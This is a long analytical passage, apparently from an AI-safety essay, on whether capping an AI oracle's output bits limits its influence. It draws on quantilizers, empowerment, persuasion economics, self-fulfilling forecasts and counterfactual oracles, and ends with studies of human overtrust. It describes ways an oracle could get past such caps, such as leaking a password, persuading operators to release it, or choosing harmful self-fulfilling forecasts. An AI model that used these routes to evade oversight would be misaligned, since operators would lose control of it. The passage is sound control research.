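The union bound can also be read as a limit on how much deliberate choice can raise a message's probability. A random draw from 2^n messages picks each one with probability 1/2^n. A sender that chooses deliberately can raise that probability to at most 1, a factor of 2^n. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same kind of limit to actions.

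Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the situation, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

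*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given action. So if harm is never counted as negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trading plans that people would ordinarily use causes a market crash. A 0.1-quantilizer told to make money will then cause a crash at most one time in 1,000, even if all the dangerous plans look highly profitable. A 0.001-quantilizer could cause one up to one time in ten.

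With q = 1/1,024, the factor is the same as for a 10-bit message. Operators could get much the same effect from a low-bandwidth oracle by drawing 1,024 plans from the base distribution themselves and having the oracle pick one. Even if each plan were a thousand pages long, the oracle's choice would raise the expected harm by a factor of at most 1,024, because the oracle would contribute only ten bits of selection and the plans would come from what people ordinarily do. The same would hold for an oracle that picked one of 1,024 proteins drawn from those that laboratories already make, rather than writing its own sequence.

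People can check that a limit on messages is being kept by counting the messages, without knowing what goes on in the box. A quantilizer is safe only if it really ranks and samples as described, which its makers have to trust. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train such a system is an open problem.

Both designs also depend on a good starting point. If the base distribution consists of random keystrokes, almost none of which do anything useful, q has to be tiny for the system to achieve anything, which makes the factor 1/q enormous. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

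Carey identifies a further condition by splitting the true value of an action into the part that designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages -k in human demonstrations, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q through it. This bound can fail if the hidden part is sometimes positive, because benefits and harms that cancel out across the demonstrations may not cancel out across the actions the quantilizer selects. Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, yet a 0.5-quantilizer may pick only from the harmful half and lose 100 every time.

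He also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers by the true measure in all three tasks, but had mixed results against plain imitation of the demonstrations. A 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than imitation at hopping, while quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game. Carey's systems learned from limited samples of human play and only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence of how hard a quantilizer is to build than of whether the theorem holds.

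## Do few bits mean a small effect on the world?

The 2^n bound limits the chance that a sender will do harm, but it doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Researchers have proposed several measures of influence in bits. If one of them measured the size of an effect, a cap on output might also cap the effect.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines *optimization power* as a measure of how small a target a system hits. It is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If there are eight possible outcomes and the system gets the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is a quarter and the system has exerted 2 bits. Getting the best outcome would take 3 bits.

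Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the fraction with a probability:

optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good by default),

where the default is what would happen if the system did not act, or took some standard action.

An n-bit cap on output does limit optimization power if the default is a message drawn at random from the permitted list. The draw matches the system's choice one time in 2^n, so any result the system can bring about every time represents at most n bits of optimization power.

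However, this limits only how improbable the result is. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit, and so does forcing the switch for a hallway light. His measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it does not depend on how much better one is than the other.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure of optimisation that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. Measuring each outcome's value from the worst outcome fails because adding a disaster that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes can make the score as low as one likes. Another version, based on work by John Wentworth, makes each extra bit equal to one extra unit of value. But units of value are arbitrary, so writing the same preferences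 on a scale twice as large would double the system's measured power.

The score also depends heavily on the default. A commenter on the same article describes two buttons: one produces the best world its user could want, and the other produces a taco. If the default is a random press, choosing the better button scores 1 bit. If the default treats every possible arrangement of the world as equally likely, the same press scores an enormous number of bits, because almost no arrangements are that good. The claim that a one-bit system exerts only one bit of optimization power therefore depends on a default in which the buttons already exist.

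### Empowerment

A second measure leaves out preferences and asks how many different futures an agent can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them more options. *Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

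empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here I(A; S) is the mutual information between the action A and the later sensor state S, which is how much someone would learn about the action, on average, from seeing the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Empowerment, in bits, can't exceed log₂ of the number of available actions. It is the maximum mutual information between an action and its result, meaning the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The initial uncertainty is at most log₂ of the number of actions, and the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. Over T steps the limit is T times as large (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). An oracle that answers 100 yes-or-no questions therefore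 has at most 100 bits of empowerment through its declared channel, even if every answer has large consequences.

Empowerment is often well below this limit because different sequences of actions can lead to the same place. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay still. In five steps it can choose among 3,125 sequences of actions, or 11.6 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On an open floor the agent can reach only 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits, and from a corner it can reach 21, which gives 4.4 bits.

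More bits of empowerment need not mean more power to achieve goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an AI assistant that has to choose between two sets of controls for a person. The first has seven switches that don't affect anything the person could want. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or wait, so there are eight options per step and 9 bits in total. The second lets the person achieve any of four possible goals, but provides only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first set.

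Likewise, nine bits of an AI system's output could select among settings that nobody cares about, while fewer than four could be enough to achieve everything the system was aiming for.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of every state, which doesn't exist for an agent that browses websites and writes commands in ordinary language. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates it from records of what such agents did. The method converts text into lists of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to distinguish what an agent saw later from observations taken from other runs, first using only the current observation and then using the agent's action as well. The estimate of the agent's influence is how much knowing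 the action improves the predictions.

The method estimates the influence of the actions an agent tends to take, not the maximum it could have. In two small puzzles where Song and colleagues could also calculate the values directly, the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the direct calculations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The values were fractions of a bit. In a puzzle about moving around a grid, agents scored 0.19 bits when told to reason step by step and 0.01 bits without that instruction.

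In the most relevant test, the agent had to find a hidden username and password on a shopping website to reach the administrator's controls. An agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information is never negative, so the second score shows the size of error to expect. The method still identified when the agent gained control of the site, so it could be useful for monitoring.

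But 0.27 bits is very small for taking over an administrator's account. This is partly because the measure compares what follows an action with what follows the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent takes some action three times in four, taking it can raise the probability of any later state by a factor of at most 4/3, or about 0.4 bits. That limit is the same whether the account controls a small shop or a national power grid.

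Varied outcomes can also raise the estimates without reflecting more control. In one set of customer-service tasks, smaller models invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages, which raised their scores. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence on other people's beliefs, decisions and actions. This is a serious gap for judging an oracle, whose influence is all indirect.

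### What a controller has to learn

Control theory has a theorem that seems to promise a stricter limit. It uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain the state of a system is. A thermostat or an autopilot reduces entropy because it brings a system that could be in many states into one of a few. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts without looking at the system with one that measures the system first. They prove that

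entropy removed after measuring ≤ most entropy removable without measuring + information gained by measuring.

So each bit that a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that acts without measuring the state removes no entropy, because the two states remain equally likely. A controller that measures the state first learns one bit. It can then flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0 and loses one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller learns only 0.53 bits and removes the same amount of entropy.

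Once a controller has taken its measurement, the proof treats it as a blind controller facing a less uncertain system. The measurement reduces the uncertainty by the information gained, and the action can then reduce it by no more than a blind action could. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that the blind controller's best result must be taken over all possible starting conditions, because the measurement changes what the controller faces.

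The theorem's limit depends on how much a controller learns, not on how much it emits. An oracle may have read most of what people have written and still be able to emit only one bit, so the limit could be very loose for it. The proof does give a limit based on output if the message is the oracle's only link to the system, because an n-bit message can pass on at most n bits of what the oracle knows. Such an oracle can remove at most n bits of entropy from the system beyond what a fixed message could remove.

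Even a fixed message may be able to remove a lot of entropy. Suppose a train is moving at one of eight equally likely speeds. Pulling the brake stops it from any of them, which removes 3 bits of entropy and requires no information. We also can't tell from the amount of entropy removed whether stopping the train saved its passengers or left them in the path of another train.

### A password worth a million bits

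Learning n more bits can give a system more than n more bits of influence, for example when those bits are a password. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore does not extend to a general limit of one more bit of influence for each bit learned.

Suppose a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The sender submits a guess with the message. If the guess is right, the whole message gets through, and otherwise the receiver gets only zeros. A sender that doesn't know the password will guess it about once in 10^15 attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt. Once it learns the password, it gets a million bits through every time. Learning 50 bits has multiplied the sender's influence by 2^50, when the rule would have allowed it to add only 50 bits.

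This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the message overwrites a million random bits in a computer's memory, so that a successful sender removes a million bits of entropy. The theorem's first term is the most entropy that a blind controller could remove from any starting condition. In one such condition, the password is the one the controller always submits, so the first term is already a million bits. Knowing the password adds at most 50 bits.

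The danger with an oracle limited to 50 bits is that it gives the password to somebody else, who can then send the million-bit message that exceeds the oracle's own limit. The password multiplies that person's influence by 2^50, the factor that the theorem on misuse allows for a 50-bit message. The oracle selects one password out of 2^50, and the person chooses everything sent through the channel afterwards.

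A natural reply is that the 50-bit password matters only because people had already built the channel, locked it and connected it to something important. The person using the password also needs to know which machine it opens and what a message to that machine will do. On this view, the 50 bits are only the last part of a much larger body of knowledge, and it is misleading to credit them with the whole effect.

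The reply is right about where the influence comes from, but counting all the knowledge involved doesn't give a new limit. A description of the world's rules is longer than the influence it makes possible if it has a separate instruction for every bit that changes. However, rules can be much shorter than that. "If the password is right, copy everything that follows" works for a million bits as well as for ten, so the total knowledge a person needs can be much smaller than the effect.

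The reply is also little comfort to anyone running an oracle, because many such arrangements already exist and the oracle doesn't have to build them. Bank accounts, industrial control systems and military chains of command are all designed so that a short, correct signal can have a large effect. The oracle's operators may even build a new one, since people usually ask a question intending to act on the answer. The reply does suggest a practical way to find out what an oracle's answer could do, which is to look at what people have connected to it.

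### Selection and stakes

Bits measure how finely a sender can select among outcomes, not how much is at stake between them. An oracle that uses one bit to cast the deciding vote on whether a country goes to war has far more at stake than one that uses 10 bits to pick among 1,024 paint colours for a hallway, which at worst leaves the hallway an ugly colour.

The stakes in choosing from a list of messages are the difference between the best and worst outcomes that could follow from sending one. Shortening the list reduces this difference only if it removes the messages at the extremes. Cutting a list from 1,024 messages to two reduces the output from 10 bits to one, but if the remaining messages are "launch" and "do not launch", the stakes may be as high as before.

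The same distinction applies to the 2^n bound, which can limit the probability of an accident but not its severity. Suppose the bound shows that an oracle's answer has at most a one in a million chance of causing an accident. If the accident would kill one person, the expected number of deaths is at most one millionth. If it would kill a hundred million people, the same guarantee allows up to 100 expected deaths. Operators would have to find out separately how bad the accident could be.

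Humans show how much influence a narrow channel allows over time. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and remember at a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. This figure counts only information that changes the result of a task. In typing, for example, it includes the choice of key but not small differences in finger movement that produce the same letter.

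The bit rate of human speech depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and 13 for the words. Both rates are very slow by computer standards.

At 10 bits per second, a person who works eight hours a day for 250 days a year emits 72 million bits in a year and 2.9 billion in a 40-year career. That is about 360 megabytes, less than an hour of high-definition video. Presidents, generals and founders of religions have all worked within roughly this limit. The one-bit lamp, answering a question every second without a break, would emit 32 million bits in a year, nearly half the person's yearly total.

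The comparison with a president shows that a low rate of output doesn't prevent great power when other people are ready to act on that output. A general can order an army to advance in a few words because thousands of soldiers already know how to march, supply themselves and fight. The comparison doesn't show that a slow AI system would become as powerful as a president, who has legal authority and staff who expect to carry out orders.

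A narrow channel does restrict how such power works. The general can't tell each soldier where to step, and has to rely on officers to fill in the details. Similarly, an AI system with a low output limit can prompt its receivers to do things they are able and willing to do, and they may become more willing as they come to rely on its answers. Getting them to carry out a long, unfamiliar plan would be much harder, because the system would have to spell out every detail they could not supply themselves.

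## What can an adviser with its own aims achieve with one bit or one number?

A sender with few bits can often achieve the most by influencing a decision that somebody is about to make anyway. Economists have worked out how far an adviser can sway such a decision when the receiver knows what the adviser wants and draws the right conclusions from its message. Even under these assumptions, which favour the receiver, a single bit can get the adviser much of what it wants.

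### A judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. An investigation that always found the truth would give him a conviction rate of 30%. He can double that rate with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, and "innocent" for everyone else.

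Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. All 30 get a "guilty" report, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A "guilty" report therefore leaves the judge with even odds of guilt, and she convicts. She acquits after an "innocent" report, which is always correct. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximise convictions.

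Only the prosecutor benefits from the one-bit report. Without it, the judge acquits everyone and reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is again 70.

A longer report would not get him more convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can always do as well with a signal that only recommends an action, and the judge has only two actions. A one-bit limit therefore doesn't weaken this kind of persuader when the decision is yes or no. The 2^n bound doesn't help the judge either. A machine stuck on "guilty" without her knowledge would lead her to convict all 70 innocent defendants, so b is 0.7 and the bound is 1.4, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

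The judge's standard of proof does protect defendants. If she reasons correctly, her estimates of the chance of guilt after reading the report must average 30%, the figure she started with. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, convictions can make up at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of all cases, because a larger share would pull the average above 30%. That limit holds for a report of any length. Likewise, operators who think there is a one in 1,000 chance that an oracle deserves release, and who insist on being 99% sure, would release it at most about once in 990 cases, even if it could send them a book. The limit holds only if they start with the right odds and know how the oracle chooses its messages.

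### When the adviser can say anything

Kamenica and Gentzkow's key assumption is that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. The prosecutor commits to a way of producing reports before he knows what they will show. But an oracle with its own aims usually looks at the facts first and then picks an answer. A prosecutor who could do that would announce "guilty" every time. A judge who understood this would ignore him, and he would get no convictions.

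| What the judge receives | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 30 |
| The truth | 30 | 0 |
| A report the prosecutor designed and cannot alter | 60 | 30 |
| Whatever the prosecutor likes, and she knows it | 0 | 30 |
| Whatever the prosecutor likes, and she believes it | 100 | 70 |

The last row is the most worrying for an oracle, because its operators may not know its aims. The theory assumes that people reason well, so experiments would have to show how readily they believe a bare recommendation.

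Most advisers share some of their receiver's interests, so their messages are worth something even if nothing binds them. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says about it. They find that the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval holds the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

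Lecture slides from Columbia University cover a case in which each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the outcome and the one it wants. Suppose only the sender knows a number, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The sender wants the receiver to spend exactly that amount, and the receiver wants to spend 5 more. Exact reports can't work, because the sender would understate the number by 5 and the receiver would learn to add 5 back. Reports that give only a range can work if the nearest false range would move spending too far to be worth reporting. Under the slides' formula, each range has to be 20 narrower than the one below it, so there can be at most three: below 53, from 53 to 87, and above 87.

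So the receiver gets no more than 1.6 bits from this adviser, even through a channel that could carry a million. If the two disagreed by 1 instead of 5, the adviser could report one of seven intervals, or 2.8 bits. If they disagreed by 25 or more, the receiver would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, and can convey nothing when they are directly opposed. A conflict of interest can restrict communication more than a cap the operators impose, as long as the receiver knows how large the conflict is.

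An AI system might be able to commit to a rule for picking its answers, for instance if its operators could read that rule. It may not need to, because the same outcomes arise if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to disclose (Kamenica, 2019). An oracle that can prove what it says and lets people see which questions it investigated could be as persuasive as the prosecutor.

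Partial commitment can be enough too, so an adviser that is honest only most of the time may lose none of its power to persuade. In the model of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender can sometimes replace an official report with a message of his choice. Suppose the prosecutor can replace one report in five. He always replaces it with "guilty", and makes up for this by ordering a more careful investigation that wrongly incriminates only two in seven of the innocent. A "guilty" report is then exactly as credible as before, and the judge still convicts 60 in 100 defendants. If he can replace more than three reports in seven, even a flawless investigation can't make "guilty" believable, and convictions fall to zero.

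An adviser's inability to commit can also hurt the people it is trying to help. In one example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's strength makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. The example then adds an AI system that can observe the defender's strength, aims to help the defender and can publicly prove what it reports. If the defender is strong, the system reveals this, the attacker stays away and the payoff rises to 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which lowers the payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would do better if the system always stayed silent, but the system can't commit to that because it would speak whenever the defender was strong. It does this harm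 without lying and with at most one bit of output, the choice between speaking and staying silent.

### What a shortage of messages costs the sender

One bit was enough for the prosecutor because the judge had only two options. When the receiver has more, a limit on the number of messages can leave the sender worse off. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies senders who can commit to a design but have only k messages. Its main example is a loan officer who can investigate a borrower as thoroughly as she likes but must report one of the bank's fixed grades.

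In a small case that fits their model, exactly one of four projects will succeed, with chances of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. A foundation funds a project only if it is at least 80% sure that the project will succeed, but its adviser wants it to fund any project, whether or not it will succeed. If the adviser can send only one of two messages, its best plan is to recommend the first project whenever that project would succeed and in one-sixth of the other cases. The recommendation is then right 80% of the time, so the foundation follows it and funds the project in half of all cases.

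A third message doubles this. The adviser recommends whichever of the top three projects will succeed. When the fourth would succeed, it recommends one of the other three, choosing each in proportion to its chance of success. Each recommendation is then right 85% of the time, so the foundation always pays. A fourth message wouldn't help this adviser, but an honest adviser would need it to identify the right project every time.

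Aybas and Turkel prove that, when payoffs are never negative, adding one message to k messages raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times what it can get with k. A third message can therefore at most triple the sender's payoff, a fourth can at most double it, and a twelfth can add at most 20%. This gives operators reason to expect a cap to have the largest effect when it allows only a few messages and the decision has many options. In a yes-or-no decision, a cap of two or more messages doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, because the sender needs only as many messages as the receiver has actions to get its full payoff.

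A sender that faces many decisions at once can get around much of a shortage. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, consider a firm with a long list of projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve only those they think at least 7/8 likely to be good. With a two-way message for each project, the firm can get 4/7 of them approved, or about 57%. (The investors break even on these, so the messages benefit only the firm.)

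If the firm can send only one such message for every two projects and uses each on a single project, investors approve 2/7 of all projects, or 29%. The firm does better by using each message for a pair. It praises the pair whenever both projects are good, one time in six when only one is good, and never when both are bad. Each project in a praised pair then has a 7/8 chance of being good, so investors approve both, and the approval rate rises to a third. By grouping more and more projects together, the firm can approach an approval rate of 52%.

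It cannot exceed that figure. Le Treust and Tomala show that the mutual information between the facts and the messages can't exceed the channel's capacity, and that this caps the sender's payoff. A limit of half a bit per project reduces the firm's payoff so little because the unrestricted plan used only about 0.69 bits per project. With one bit for every ten projects, the same equations give an approval rate of about 18%. Bandwidth does limit persuasion here, but only a very tight cap has much effect. A cap on each answer also restricts the system less than it seems to if the system can plan its answers to many questions together.

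### Forecasts that bring about what they state

In the examples so far, the adviser has influenced only what people believed about the facts, but a forecast can also change the facts themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a made-up rule for company profits. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the adviser forecasts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so a forecast that would have been correct if kept private becomes wrong when it is published.

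Revising the forecast to 7.8 doesn't help, because the company then earns 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. An oracle rewarded for being right will state 10.5 and so raise the company's profit by 75%, even if it doesn't care about the company. It can't choose a different number and still be right.

In other situations, more than one number can be correct. Suppose depositors have heard rumours about a bank. If they leave their money in, there is a 10% chance that bad loans will make it fail within the month. If they all try to withdraw, the chance of failure is 99%. Everyone reads the oracle's forecast. A forecast of 10% would keep them calm and a forecast of 99% would make them all try to withdraw, so either forecast would be correct.

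Either number would pass the check, but the oracle's choice between them decides whether the bank survives. The *free choice* left to an oracle is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers that would pass the check, so here it is one bit. Shortening the answer from a percentage to "will fail" or "will survive" would not remove that bit.

An oracle may pick the run without aiming to hurt anyone. Suppose its designers score it by squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 10% has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A forecast of 99% has an expected error of about 0.01, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. A system that only minimises its expected error will therefore publish 99% and ruin the bank.

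Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a question with three self-fulfilling answers. A founder and her investors will read an oracle's estimate of her startup's chances, and their effort and money depend on it. Estimates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct, although 0.8 would do so only precariously. He notes that economists proved in the 1950s that a public prediction can be correct despite its own influence. Suppose people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. They may be equal at more than one, and Heitzig calls whatever rule the oracle uses to choose among those forecasts a lever that it could learn to pull.

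### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for pulling that lever. After the oracle answers, a random device usually lets people read the answer. In that case the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, the device triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle on it. The reward is

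R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F.

Persuading people therefore doesn't raise the oracle's score, and the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if no one reads its answer. This protection doesn't depend on the answer's length, so the operators can ask for as much detail as the automatic system can score.

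The weakness of this method is that the system predicts what will happen if nobody sees its answer, so the prediction can be wrong when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts were erased but not when they were public, because their rule made a company earn 30% more than any public forecast.

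Heitzig objects that anyone who asks such an oracle a question already knows that the premise is false, since they are going to read the answer. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the question. If the oracle forecasts 1,000 deaths from a flood and the city then evacuates, the forecast doesn't come true, but it gave the city the warning it needed. A founder who wants to know how her startup will do after everyone has read the estimate doesn't find out, because the oracle predicts what would happen if no one read it. The oracle can also confirm a bad outcome. If depositors would run on their bank without seeing a forecast, the oracle puts the chance of a run at 99%, even though publishing a figure of 10% would have stopped them.

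Some questions don't work because an erasure can leave no outcome to score. "Will this treatment cure the patient?" gets a useful answer only if doctors still try the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and include the effects of the second one's answer in its forecast.

For the low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are top answer preserving, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The question about the bank fails this test because the best answer is "will survive" (right 90% of the time) if the oracle leaves its answer blank, but "will fail" (right 99% of the time) if it is free to speak. Asking which of five banks made the most bad loans last year would pass, because announcing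 the answer can't change which loans were made. The test therefore tends to exclude forecasts of panics, elections and prices, which people would especially like to have.

### Taking the choice away from the oracle

Heitzig accepts that answers influence the world, since people ask in order to act on what they hear. He wants to remove the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set has to satisfy

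C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the probability that results if people act as though C′ had been the answer. So a reader may narrow the answer down in any way, and whatever then happens still lies within it. The set also contains nothing that no reading could bring about. Several sets may qualify, but a theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle must report that one.

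If Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals, the interval often runs from the probability that would hold without an answer to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly revising the forecast from there. This holds if higher forecasts never lower the true probability, the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it. The same method gives an interval of 6 to 10.5 for Armstrong and O'Rourke's company.

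The rule can leave out some self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, the chance of success without an answer is 0.4. This is below the tipping point of 0.8, so revision leads down to 0.1, and the smallest set excludes 0.8 and 0.9. A second rule, which must include every self-fulfilling value, gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls choosing between the two rules a real modelling choice. The designers make it in advance, as the proposal intends, but it still affects what people read. For a bank that is stable without a forecast, the first rule gives 10% and leaves out the possibility of a run. The second could give a range from 10% to 99%, which might itself alarm depositors.

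Both rules also require the oracle to estimate how people would react to every answer it might give. Only the estimate for the answer it does give can be compared with a real outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the other answers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal by separating predicting from choosing. Its Predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and no step of its training may reward or select it for the effects of its published answers. This also rules out choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use. That is what *disinterested* means in the title. The Predictor can still predict the effects of an answer, because it treats publication as an action from outside. For the bank, it would predict a 10% chance of failure if 10% is published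 and a 99% chance if 99% is published.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that the Predictor still gives after accounting for the publication of q. If several numbers qualify, it picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lower risk of harm. If none does, it can take the one that comes closest. For the bank it would publish 10%. The one bit of free choice remains, but code that people can read now makes that choice. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a criterion for this step, though he points out that the Scaffold publishes one answer while his method gives a set.

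The proposal so far consists of requirements and a partly formal argument, with no working system. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one whose published answers would cause a given harm with more than a set probability, even with a filter that withholds risky answers. They prove that the chance of training one is at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both are small, because a harmful plan would need many errors that fit together and nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

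This argument is strongest for elaborate plots. It sets aside harms that a single mistaken prediction could easily cause, and one wrong number may be enough to make a fragile bank fail. It also excludes honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, as well as misuse. Someone who wanted the bank to fail could ask the Predictor which published figure would bring it down, and an honest Predictor would give the correct answer.

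## How far do people follow a bare recommendation or score?

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom knows how the prosecutor designed his report, so she can decide how much weight to give it. People who get a recommendation from a machine rarely know how it was produced. Researchers have given people with real or simulated authority a single word or number and recorded whether it changed their decisions. In simulations, most people deferred even to random advice, but judges in real courts mostly kept to their own view.

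### Simulations in which most people gave way

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to pretend they were directing armed drones. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. The participant then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Participants didn't know that the robot's answers were random.

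In the first experiment, 135 participants kept their answer in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed with them and changed it in 58.3% of cases when it disagreed. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decision about firing was the opposite of the one their first answer implied. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their own to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, barely better than guessing. In a second experiment, 423 people online switched in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

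The second experiment also tested how much the robot's manner mattered. One version was an animated humanoid that talked, gestured and reacted to the participant's choices. Another was a machine that explained the task aloud at the start and then showed only "enemy" or "ally" in a text box. People gave way to the humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to the machine in 65.1%, so cutting the output to one bit per round reduced the adviser's influence by less than three percentage points.

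Removing an adviser's reasons makes just as little difference, at least for one moral question. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice written by ChatGPT, either a one-sentence recommendation alone or a recommendation with several sentences of argument.

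| Advice from ChatGPT | Advised to push: thought it right | Advised not to push: thought it right |
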